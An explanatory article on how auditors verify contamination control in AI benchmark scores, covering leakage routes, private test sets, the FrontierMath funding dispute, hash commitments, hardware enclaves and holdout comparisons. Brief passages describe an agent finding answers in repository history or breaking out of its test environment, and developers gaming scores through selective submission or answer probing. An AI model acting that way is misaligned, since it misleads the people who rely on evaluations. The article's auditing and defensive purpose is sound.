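# Verifying contamination control in AI benchmark results

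## What benchmark contamination is and what an auditor must establish

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task is an item, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. For example, a model that solves 3,000 of the 5,000 competition problems in the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, scores 60%. Developers (the organisations that train the models) publish their scores, and other people use them to rank models, choose between them and decide where to deploy them.

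All of those uses assume that the model worked the answers out. Contamination means that information about the answers reached the model by some route other than the ability under test, so it didn't have to work them out. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on the same exam, one by reasoning and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Their marks are identical, so only knowing how the examiner ran the exam can distinguish them. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, notes that the training text of language models is rarely available, so people testing a model usually can't check what it was trained on either. Here, an auditor is a third party who checks a developer's claim about a score, often without access to that text.

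### Where test items get in

Language models go through several rounds of training, and an item can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. For a text of *T* tokens, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Lowering the loss means making the training text more probable. If a crawl of the web picks up a page of benchmark questions with their answers, those become more probable too.

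Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller collection of prompts with good answers, but computes it only on the answers. Benchmarks already come in this format, so they are easy to mix in. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.47% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On two of the six, the contaminated model also beat a version fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

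In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward, say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A test item can enter training as one of these problems. This contamination is harder to detect because many detection methods look for text to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability, and the reinforcement learning objective doesn't directly raise the probability of any particular text. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted test items at this stage and found that existing methods did little better than guessing.

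Items can also leak after release. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, note that users of a deployed model may unintentionally give it benchmark material. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through their web interfaces. This exposure does not establish that the developers trained on those samples.

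### Exposure and inflation

The simplest definition of contamination, and the one Cheng and colleagues start from, is that the training set and the test set overlap. *ConStat* (2024), which presents a detection method, instead defines contamination by its outcome: the score has stopped being a reliable guide to performance elsewhere. These are different facts, and it helps to have a word for each. Exposure is the fact that an item, in any form, was in the training data, whether or not it raised the score. Inflation is the part of the score that is due to contamination. For exposed items the two are related by

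$$\text{inflation} = f \times (a_{\text{seen}} - a_{\text{unseen}})$$

where *f* is the fraction of items with exposure, a_seen is the model's accuracy on those items, and a_unseen is the accuracy it would have had on the same items without exposure. Suppose 10% of a benchmark leaked, and accuracy on the leaked items rose from 60% to 95%. Inflation is 0.10 × (95 − 60) = 3.5 points. If the model gets 60% of the other items right as well, the developer reports 63.5% where the clean figure would be 60%.

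An auditor cannot measure a_unseen from the finished model. It is the accuracy the model would have had on the leaked items if it had not seen them. An auditor who knew which items had leaked might compare the model's 95% accuracy on those items with its 60% on the rest. If 10% of the items leaked, this comparison gives an inflation of 3.5 points. But the leaked items may be easier than the rest. If the model would have got 80% of them right without seeing them, the inflation is 1.5 points.

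In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) got around this by creating both models. Singh wrote 2,048 new four-option programming tasks, each requiring an arbitrary fact that could not be derived from the question. Singh then fine-tuned two versions of each model on the facts for opposite halves of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points, depending on the model and the programming language, from a chance baseline of about 25%. These gains are the bracketed term in the formula. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks were exposed, gains of that size would raise the whole score by roughly 0.3 to 1.1 points. Singh deliberately repeated each training record 32 times and does not offer the results as an estimate of the effect of ordinary web leakage.

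The score gap between contaminated and clean models can also nearly disappear during pretraining and return later, so an auditor who tests only the pretrained models can miss the contamination. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two test sets, one of school mathematics problems and one of short Python exercises, into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. The contaminated models' scores spiked, then fell until they were about level with those of the clean models. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data, the gap reopened to more than 2 points in nearly every case and as much as 4.

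The effect of contamination also depends on how many copies of the test set are in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained very small models from scratch on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to about 10 copies and jumped to the ceiling at about 100.

It is less clear how much a leaked item helps with related ones. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, the gains vanished when the problems were reworded or given new numbers. Paraphrasing barely changed the effects Singh found, probably because the model had to retain only one short fact rather than a page of working. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that, after reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on related benchmarks that had not leaked. This complicates the formula,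 which assumes that exposure to one item does not change accuracy on the others. It also suggests that some of the gain from a leak may be real skill.

### Five routes to the answer

The leaks discussed so far have been of the item itself. Angulo and colleagues argue that this is one of five routes to contamination, and they sort the routes by the remedy each one bypasses.

*Direct* contamination, the familiar kind, occurs when a web crawl used for training includes a public benchmark and its answers. Paraphrases and translations of the items also count. The remedy is to keep the items private or remove them from the data before training.

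In *derivative* contamination, the benchmark item stays secret but its source material is public. For example, a private clinical-genomics benchmark might be based on case reports that are available on the web. A model trained on those reports can recall the link between a gene and a disorder without having seen the question. To prevent this, benchmark writers have to track where their sources have appeared, or write items that no single source answers.

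*Temporal* contamination occurs when the training data run past the date of the event an item asks the model to predict. For example, a model asked to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disorder may instead recall the published discovery. The remedy is to ask only about matters that were still unresolved at the training cutoff.

In the *distributional* route, a new, private item can still follow an old pattern. A model may do well on freshly written word problems and then fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Evaluators can vary the items in ways that shouldn't matter and report how much the score changes, or they can generate new items from a published procedure. According to Angulo and colleagues, this route changes what the score measures and leaves no sign of inflation. The formula doesn't apply here because no particular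 item leaked, so *f* has no value.

The last route, *acquired* contamination, happens during the test. An AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools) might find the fix for a software bug in the version history of the repository it is supposed to repair. Whoever runs the test can clean the environment, cut off the network and read the transcripts afterwards. If the agent breaks out of the environment, the remaining control is monitoring at the boundary, which can detect a breach but not prevent it.

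Their central claim is that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. Keeping the genomics questions private does not keep the case reports out of the training data. A private question may ask about a discovery the model has already learned about, and a private word problem can still follow a stock template. Keeping the answers out of the training data also doesn't help if the test environment contains a copy.

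The claim is partly true by definition, because Angulo and colleagues define direct contamination as exposure that holding the benchmark out would have prevented. A private test set can also give more protection than the claim suggests if its writers work from unpublished sources and recent events. That extra protection comes from the sources and dates, so an auditor has to check those separately. The taxonomy doesn't show how often each route occurs. Angulo and colleagues have not yet tested it against a broad set of documented cases, so it is not evidence that the five routes matter equally.

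Choosing between training recipes by their benchmark scores fits the scheme poorly. Developers can do this without bad faith, and it lets the test shape the model even though no test item enters the training data. *ConStat* treats this as a source of contamination. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of benchmarks, describes a slow version in which a whole field adapts its methods to a popular test, and compares it to repeated use of a validation set (the data on which developers tune a model).

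### What an auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can check depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives the usual labels for types of access, but contamination work needs to split the last one in two.

| Access to | What the auditor can do | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Put questions to the model and read its replies | Black-box |
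| Log-probabilities | Also read the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a piece of text | Grey-box |
| Model weights | Run, probe and retrain the model itself | White-box |
| Training data | Search the data for items and their sources | Outside-the-box |
| Staff and logs | Ask who filtered what, and check the answer against records | Outside-the-box |

Having one of these kinds of access does not guarantee having the others. Anyone can download an open model's weights without learning what its developer trained it on. Authors also use the labels differently. Cheng and colleagues, for example, classify searches of the training data as white-box detection. So a developer's promise of "white-box access" may or may not include the training data, which is what a contamination auditor most wants.

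Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers often restrict external evaluators to black-box access. Under their proposed disclosure scheme, evaluators could query the training data only at the level that grants the most access. At the other extreme, a developer gives only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR, an independent evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four grades of audit. From the second grade up, auditors would receive samples of training logs and subsets of training data. Checking a subset can reveal leaked test items but can't rule out leaks in the rest of the data.

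Angulo and colleagues observe that whoever runs a test can usually deal with two of the five routes, the distributional and the acquired, without the developer's help, because varying the items requires no training data and the tester already has the transcripts. Dealing with the other three often requires the training data or a verified cutoff date, which only the developer has. This is one reason the disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an entry.

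### Three claims an auditor may have to confirm

Suppose a developer publishes a score with a statement that it filters benchmark questions out of its training data. A client might ask an auditor to confirm that the filter exists, that it was used for this model, or that this score is not inflated.

It is easiest to confirm that the filter exists. The auditor reads the code and the policy, and perhaps runs the filter on a sample. To confirm that the filter was used, the auditor needs records of which datasets went through it, when, and which version of the benchmark it searched for. The filter may cover the pretraining text but miss the problem sets that another team assembled for reinforcement learning, or it may have been introduced after this model finished training. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns more generally that auditors can be right about the component they examined but wrong in the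 broader conclusion they draw from it.

Accountants have rules for keeping such claims apart. A SOC 1 report covers the controls at a service company that are relevant to its clients' financial reporting. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025), a Type 1 report examines the design of the controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also examines whether they worked over a period, typically six to twelve months. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US body that oversees company auditors, separates the opinion on a company's controls from the opinion on its financial statements. Good controls make accurate accounts more likely, but the auditor still has to check the accounts.

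Similarly, a filter can run correctly and still leave a score contaminated. One that looks for copied wording can let rephrased items through, and it doesn't cover the other four routes. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased items lifted a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4, a far larger model. A filter that fails doesn't necessarily change the score, either. If it misses five copies of a test set, Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest an effect of anywhere from nothing to about 4 points, depending on later training. Singh concludes that an audit needs evidence of exposure and a separate estimate of its effect, which seems right.

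Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for any meaningful audit, but they grant that it cannot show whether a developer follows best practice. An auditor who has the model's answers but not its training data therefore can't confirm that contamination controls exist or operate, however many questions they ask. The score is a little easier to check, because the auditor can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does as well on them. This only estimates a_unseen, and the estimate is no better than the match in difficulty between the new questions and the old.

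## Private test sets and who has seen them

The easiest way to have unseen questions is to hold some back from the start. The owner of a private test set keeps its items from the public and, in the strict case, from the developer too. Angulo and colleagues warn that such a set prevents only direct contamination, but they assume the items are secret. Secrecy depends on everyone who has handled the items, and for one of the best-known private benchmarks this includes OpenAI.

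### Where a private item can leak

A test question can leak while it is being written, since its writer may draft it in a shared online document, email it to a colleague or try it on a chatbot to see whether it is hard enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to prevent such leaks when it built FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors. These rules apply to the writers, so a funder whose contract entitles it to a copy can still see the problems.

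Until someone runs the test, the finished items sit on a server, where an insider or an intruder could copy them. To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send every question to the developer's computers, and the test's secrecy then depends on the developer's policy for keeping and reusing prompts. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites the review behind the estimate of 4.7 million exposed samples, which also found that 42% of the papers it covered may have leaked data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. Even a developer that wants to keep test questions out of its training data may struggle to distinguish them from its users' other prompts. The evaluator usually keeps the answers, which helps, but a developer who noticed the questions could pay experts to solve them.

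Evaluators can sometimes run a model without using its developer's servers. According to the results page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI ran the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 on Fireworks, a separate hosting company, for data security. It first checked on public benchmarks that the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own servers. Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI settled for a random sample of 100 problems and a larger margin of error. Evaluators don't have this option with closed models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, staff tested three of them by entering 48 of the hardest problems into the developers' ordinary web apps, with web search switched on. If a model copied part of a problem into a search query, the search provider also received that part.

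Readers can also check logs and transcripts, but publishing full transcripts reveals the test items. Epoch AI therefore points readers to the logs for its few public problems. This protects the private problems, which make up most of the set, but outsiders can't read how a model reached its answers on them.

Testing a closed model makes a test set less secret, so some owners divide their items into tiers. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, has three. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models over their developers' servers, and accepts that those tasks have had some exposure. It keeps the fully private tasks for competition entries that run without internet access. A model available only through its developer's servers can't be tested on the fully private tasks, so its score has to come from the semi-private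 ones, whose secrecy depends on developers' promises about what they do with prompts.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored a little over 25% on the benchmark. Fortune (2025) puts the scores of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini below 2%. Also on 20 December, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. About a month later, a contractor complained online that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing of OpenAI's connection to the benchmark.

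Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI was still finalising those 50, which OpenAI would also own, but OpenAI would receive only their statements. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received just before the o3 announcement. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know even that.

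Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Nat McAleese of OpenAI made a broader claim, saying publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. A developer could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use scores on them to choose between versions of a model.

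Besiroglu also pointed to a holdout set, unseen by OpenAI, that allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently. But Epoch AI was still developing that set. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's reporting was accurate, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

An outsider could have checked very little of this when OpenAI announced the score:

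| Fact | Who could confirm it | What an outsider had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paid for the benchmark | Epoch AI and OpenAI | An acknowledgement in the paper, from 20 December |
| OpenAI held most of the problems and solutions | Epoch AI and OpenAI, from the contract | Nothing until the following month |
| OpenAI lacked the holdout solutions | Epoch AI, from its own records | Epoch AI's word, about an unfinished set |
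| OpenAI did not train on the rest | OpenAI | A verbal agreement and a public denial |
| o3 scored about 25% | OpenAI, which ran the test | A demonstration of an unreleased model on unpublished problems |

Epoch AI could have settled the first two rows by publishing the contract's access terms at launch, or by turning down a contract that forbade it. Confirming the fourth requires OpenAI's training records. A better written agreement would only have given OpenAI more to lose by breaking its word. Re-running the test later doesn't settle the fifth, because Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's runs. Those runs may have used a different set of problems (180, rather than the 290 in Epoch AI's own runs), more computing power or better tools.

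Epoch AI has disclosed more since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current results page, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems. Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions for the other 20, which is stricter than the original holdout. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and five of them were among the withheld 20, so this result shows no sign that access helped. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement.

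If the clause about written permission is still in force, an outside auditor who wants to inspect OpenAI's FrontierMath problems to check OpenAI's score needs the company's written permission.

### What a hash commitment proves

An owner can fix the contents of a secret test without revealing them, using a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash. Changing one comma gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A commitment works like this:

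1. The owner puts the items in a fixed order and format, as a file *x*, and picks a long random string *r*.
2. Before any model takes the test, the owner publishes *h* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *x*), with the date.
3. The owner keeps *r* and *x* secret during testing.
4. Later, the owner gives *r* and *x* to an auditor, who computes the hash again and compares it with *h*.

The random string stops people from testing a guess about the items by hashing the guessed file and seeing whether the hash matches.

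*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses a version of this for medical physics calculations. Ten public programs generate the items. Each takes a seed, a number that determines all its random choices, and produces a problem with new values. Nusrat derived the test seeds from a secret 32-byte key with HMAC-SHA256, a hash that nobody can compute without the key. Anyone can therefore generate practice problems, but only the holder of the key can generate the 1,200 test items. Nusrat then published a SHA-256 hash of the sorted list of item identifiers and parameter hashes, which fixes the numbers in the items. Published hashes of the software packages fix the wording and the grader. An auditor who received the key could rebuild the test and check it against these hashes. If the items leak, Nusrat can generate a new set with a new key.

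A match proves that the items are the ones the owner committed to, so the owner can't have swapped hard items for easy ones after seeing the scores. It doesn't rule out that a developer had every item before the owner computed the hash, or collected them from its own servers afterwards. Nusrat acknowledges that the test prompts go to each model's provider. The key also goes to the platform that runs the evaluation, as a secret setting, so that platform has to be trusted too. The public programs also let a developer train on an endless supply of problems in exactly the test's format, and Nusrat lists reinforcement learning on them among the benchmark's uses. This is the distributional route from Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy, and keeping the key secret does nothing to prevent it.

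A commitment also doesn't prove that the evaluator used the committed items. Rajore and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could show an auditor a good dataset and then test models on a poor one. To rule this out, the owner would have to prove, without revealing the committed file, that the test used it. A cryptographic tool called a zero-knowledge proof can do this, but it is simpler to have the hardware check the commitment as it runs the test.

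### Testing without showing the items

The leak at the prompt exists because one side has to show its secret to the other. Either the developer sees the questions or the evaluator gets the model. Rajore and colleagues built a platform that supports five arrangements, two of which avoid this:

| Arrangement | Who sees the items | Who sees the model's weights | What everyone has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
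| Developer's servers | Owner and developer | Developer | The developer |
| Open model run by the test's owner | Owner | Everyone | The owner |
| Third party runs the test | Owner and third party | Developer and third party | The third party |
| Hardware enclave | Owner | Developer | The maker of the chip |
| Encrypted computation | Owner | Developer | The cryptography, and that both sides follow the protocol |

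A hardware enclave is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run a test inside one. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip then signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the loaded software and the public half of that key. The developer and the auditor each check the fingerprint and the signature. The developer then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test items and scoring code. The enclave decrypts these, runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single overall result. It also publishes, in a public log, a second signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the items and the code. Users can later talk to the model inside an enclave and get proof that it is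 the one that was tested.

In the prototype, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 they cost on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and almost 50 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues quote a ratio of 21.7 for graphics chips, but that compares them with the unprotected processor. Memory limits also forced them to compress their model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, to 4-bit precision. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. An auditor would therefore have had a signed, verifiable score for the compressed model, which is somewhat worse than the one on offer.

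Most of that overhead came from the choice of hardware. Rajore and colleagues used Nvidia H100 graphics chips, which have a confidential mode, and found that it slowed a 7-billion-parameter Llama by about 1% and a much smaller model by 18%. They also tested encrypted computation, which is far slower. The developer's machine and the test owner's machine exchange random-looking messages to compute the model's answers jointly, without revealing either side's data to the other. The same Llama took 12.3 seconds per item instead of 0.05. Running all 5,153 items would take more than 17 hours and require exchanging about 199,000 gigabytes. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models often keep secret.

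An enclave shifts trust to the chip's maker. Schnabl and colleagues relied on Amazon, which supplied the enclaves, and they cite several published attacks on enclaves of this kind. They suggest repeating the test on different makers' hardware so that people can choose which maker's signature to trust. But this also increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the enclaves would be enough to expose the secrets.

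Still, an enclave is the best way to keep prompts from exposing the test questions, because a developer can test a closed model without receiving them. The signed statement covers only that run. If a funder had a copy of the items two years earlier and the score was inflated as a result, the enclave would still certify it.

### Private attempts and public scores

A developer can also gain from a private test without seeing any of it, by taking it many times and publishing the best result. Part of any score is luck. With *n* items and a true accuracy of *a*, the standard error of the score is

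$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 400 items and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error (σ) of a score is 2.5 points. If a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model and their scores vary independently, the best score will on average be 1.54σ, or 3.8 points, above their true accuracy. No item has leaked, so the formula for inflation from exposure gives zero. If the versions really differ, the result is harder to interpret, because the developer is also choosing the version that happens to suit this test.

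Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that a few large developers could test several unreleased versions there in private and publish only the result they liked. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the paper's account. Keeping test items secret would not prevent this kind of selective publication, and Chatbot Arena has no secret items because users write the prompts.

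Repeated scoring can also reveal the answers. If a test's owner reports exact scores on submitted answer sheets, a developer can change one answer, resubmit, and see from the score whether the change was right. Limiting submissions and rounding scores slow this down. To counter selection of the best-scoring version, whoever runs the test can publish how many versions each developer tried. Rajore and colleagues' platform posts every completed evaluation to a public leaderboard, and the log in Schnabl and colleagues' design could serve the same purpose if it named the developer behind each model. An auditor needs this count from the test's owner because it can't be worked out from the published score.

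### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If secrecy protects a benchmark, private benchmarks might be expected to stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest level anyone has reached. Their index is

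$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. When the gap is small compared with the noise, *S* is close to 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation.

The result can't support the conclusion that private test sets don't help, mainly because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. A comparison of 56 with four could miss a large difference. The study also measured how saturated each benchmark was at one time, not how quickly it became saturated.

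The index depends heavily on how test items are counted. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise as if a test of *n* items had only √*n*. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 86%, *S* is 0.86 (high saturation) when the benchmark is treated as having 20 items, but 0.05 (low saturation) when all 400 are counted. They report that only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category when all items are counted, although the ranking of benchmarks changes little.

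More importantly for an auditor, saturation is not the same as contamination. Scores bunch near the top of a test when models have learned the subject, and Akhtar and colleagues say this can be good news. FrontierMath, a mostly private benchmark, is saturating fast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores of 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, about a year and a half after scores below 2% were normal. Anthropic is not the company with access to the problems, and the obvious explanation is that the model is better at mathematics. The study by Akhtar and colleagues does support a narrower warning that developers can adapt to a test's style and format without seeing its items, so keeping the items secret does not ensure that a benchmark will last.

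### Faulty items that outsiders can't see

Keeping a test set private also prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, object that private benchmarks make independent verification harder, and that restricted datasets leak anyway, for instance when one model learns from another's outputs. They would rather publish a model's internal representation of each question instead of its text, so that models can answer the test but not train on it. This is still a proposal, and it would need a reliable way to translate between different models' representations and some protection against people reconstructing the questions.

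FrontierMath supports the first half of their complaint. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems, one because its grader had been rejecting right answers and the other because the problem itself was wrong. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% were either fixed or removed. Every model's score went up, though the ranking stayed much the same.

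For a year and a half, people had been quoting scores from a test in which two in five items were faulty, and hardly anyone outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have noticed. Such faults can also complicate a search for contamination, because a model that solves an item correctly loses marks if the answer key is wrong, while a model that has memorised the key gains them.

An auditor can learn a lot from a sample, without the owner publishing the whole test. Rajore and colleagues have the owner commit to each item separately, with its own hash or similar seal. The auditor then picks items at random, and the owner must reveal exactly those. If 100 randomly chosen items all pass, the auditor can say that at least 95% of the test is sound. A test just short of that threshold would have a 0.6% chance of passing. A benchmark as faulty as the first FrontierMath would fail much sooner. If 42% of items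 are bad, the chance that ten random ones are all good is 0.58 to the tenth power, or about 0.4%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognize a bad item. FrontierMath problems take specialists hours or days, and expert mathematicians had already vetted the ones that turned out to be wrong. Nusrat's items were much easier, but their faults also went unnoticed until after the test runs, when Nusrat read the radiation-shielding report that some of them were based on and found that they misstated one of its rules and left another point open. Four of the nine answers that the grader had marked wrong for the four best models had followed the report. Nusrat kept the committed items and grading for the published scores so that the hash would still match the test the models took. Nusrat reported the effect of the faults separately and left the corrections for the next version.

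## Comparing scores on public and unseen questions

An auditor who has some unseen questions can measure score inflation from the model's answers alone. They score the model on the public questions and on comparable questions that can't have been in its training data, then subtract the second score from the first. The difference equals inflation only if the two sets are equally hard and both are large enough to keep chance variation small relative to the difference.

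### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 public items right and 76% of 500 fresh ones. The standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1} + \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{500}} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side of the 4-point gap. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no inflation to 9 points of inflation.

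Small holdouts give much less precise scores. FrontierMath's original holdout was to have 50 problems. At an accuracy near 40%, a score on 50 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points (1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50)). If a model scored 40% on the public problems and 28% on the holdout, an auditor couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the gap.

The table shows how often an auditor would detect a true gap of 4 points, between 80% and 76%, with question sets of different sizes. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test.

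| Items in each set | Margin on the gap | Power to detect a 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 points | 10% |
| 500 | 5.1 points | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 58% |
| 1,700 | 2.8 points | 80% |

A comparison with 500 items a side would usually miss the gaps of 2 to 4 points that Kocyigit and Yildirim found.

### Writing new questions to match

The best-known set of matched questions is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned it to mirror GSM8K, a popular public set of school word problems. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded any problem whose answers didn't match. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every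 check. The team then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because large numbers make problems harder for models.

The researchers also checked how closely the new problems, called GSM1k, match those in GSM8K. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two old models, trained on text from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty, but the evidence suggests that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier.

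The most affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Chance is a poor explanation, since the margin of error with sets this large is about 3 points for a model scoring near 80%. The Phi and Mistral families also dropped at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models barely dropped. These results are now dated, because top models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K in June 2024, which leaves little room for a gap.

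A model can show no gap even if it has seen the items. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. They leaned towards thinking that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. In that case a_unseen equals a_seen, so the formula gives zero inflation however many items leaked. The lack of a gap is therefore evidence about the score, but only weak evidence about how well the developer's filter worked.

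### Questions from after the cutoff

Commissioning a set like GSM1k takes a lot of work, but programming contests produce new problems every week. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) contains 511 problems that three contest sites published between May 2023 and May 2024, with the date of each. An auditor can score a model only on problems newer than its training data, or compare its scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff.

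A DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the site LeetCode and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Codestral, a Mistral coding model, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. The collection has only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so monthly scores are rough, but a fall of about 60 points is far too large to be noise. GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same months, so harder problems don't explain DeepSeek's fall.

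The method depends on the cutoff date, which usually comes from the developer. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found no documented cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which they tested in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*. In such cases, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is safer but leaves fewer problems to test on. The method also needs a continuing supply of new problems, since this year's may be in next year's training data.

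A drop after the cutoff can also disappear when the questions are written differently. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months. Eight models showed no drop on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs, and on average scored 2.2 points higher on them. The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of papers in the same collection, and all three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On similar questions from an earlier study's papers, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower.

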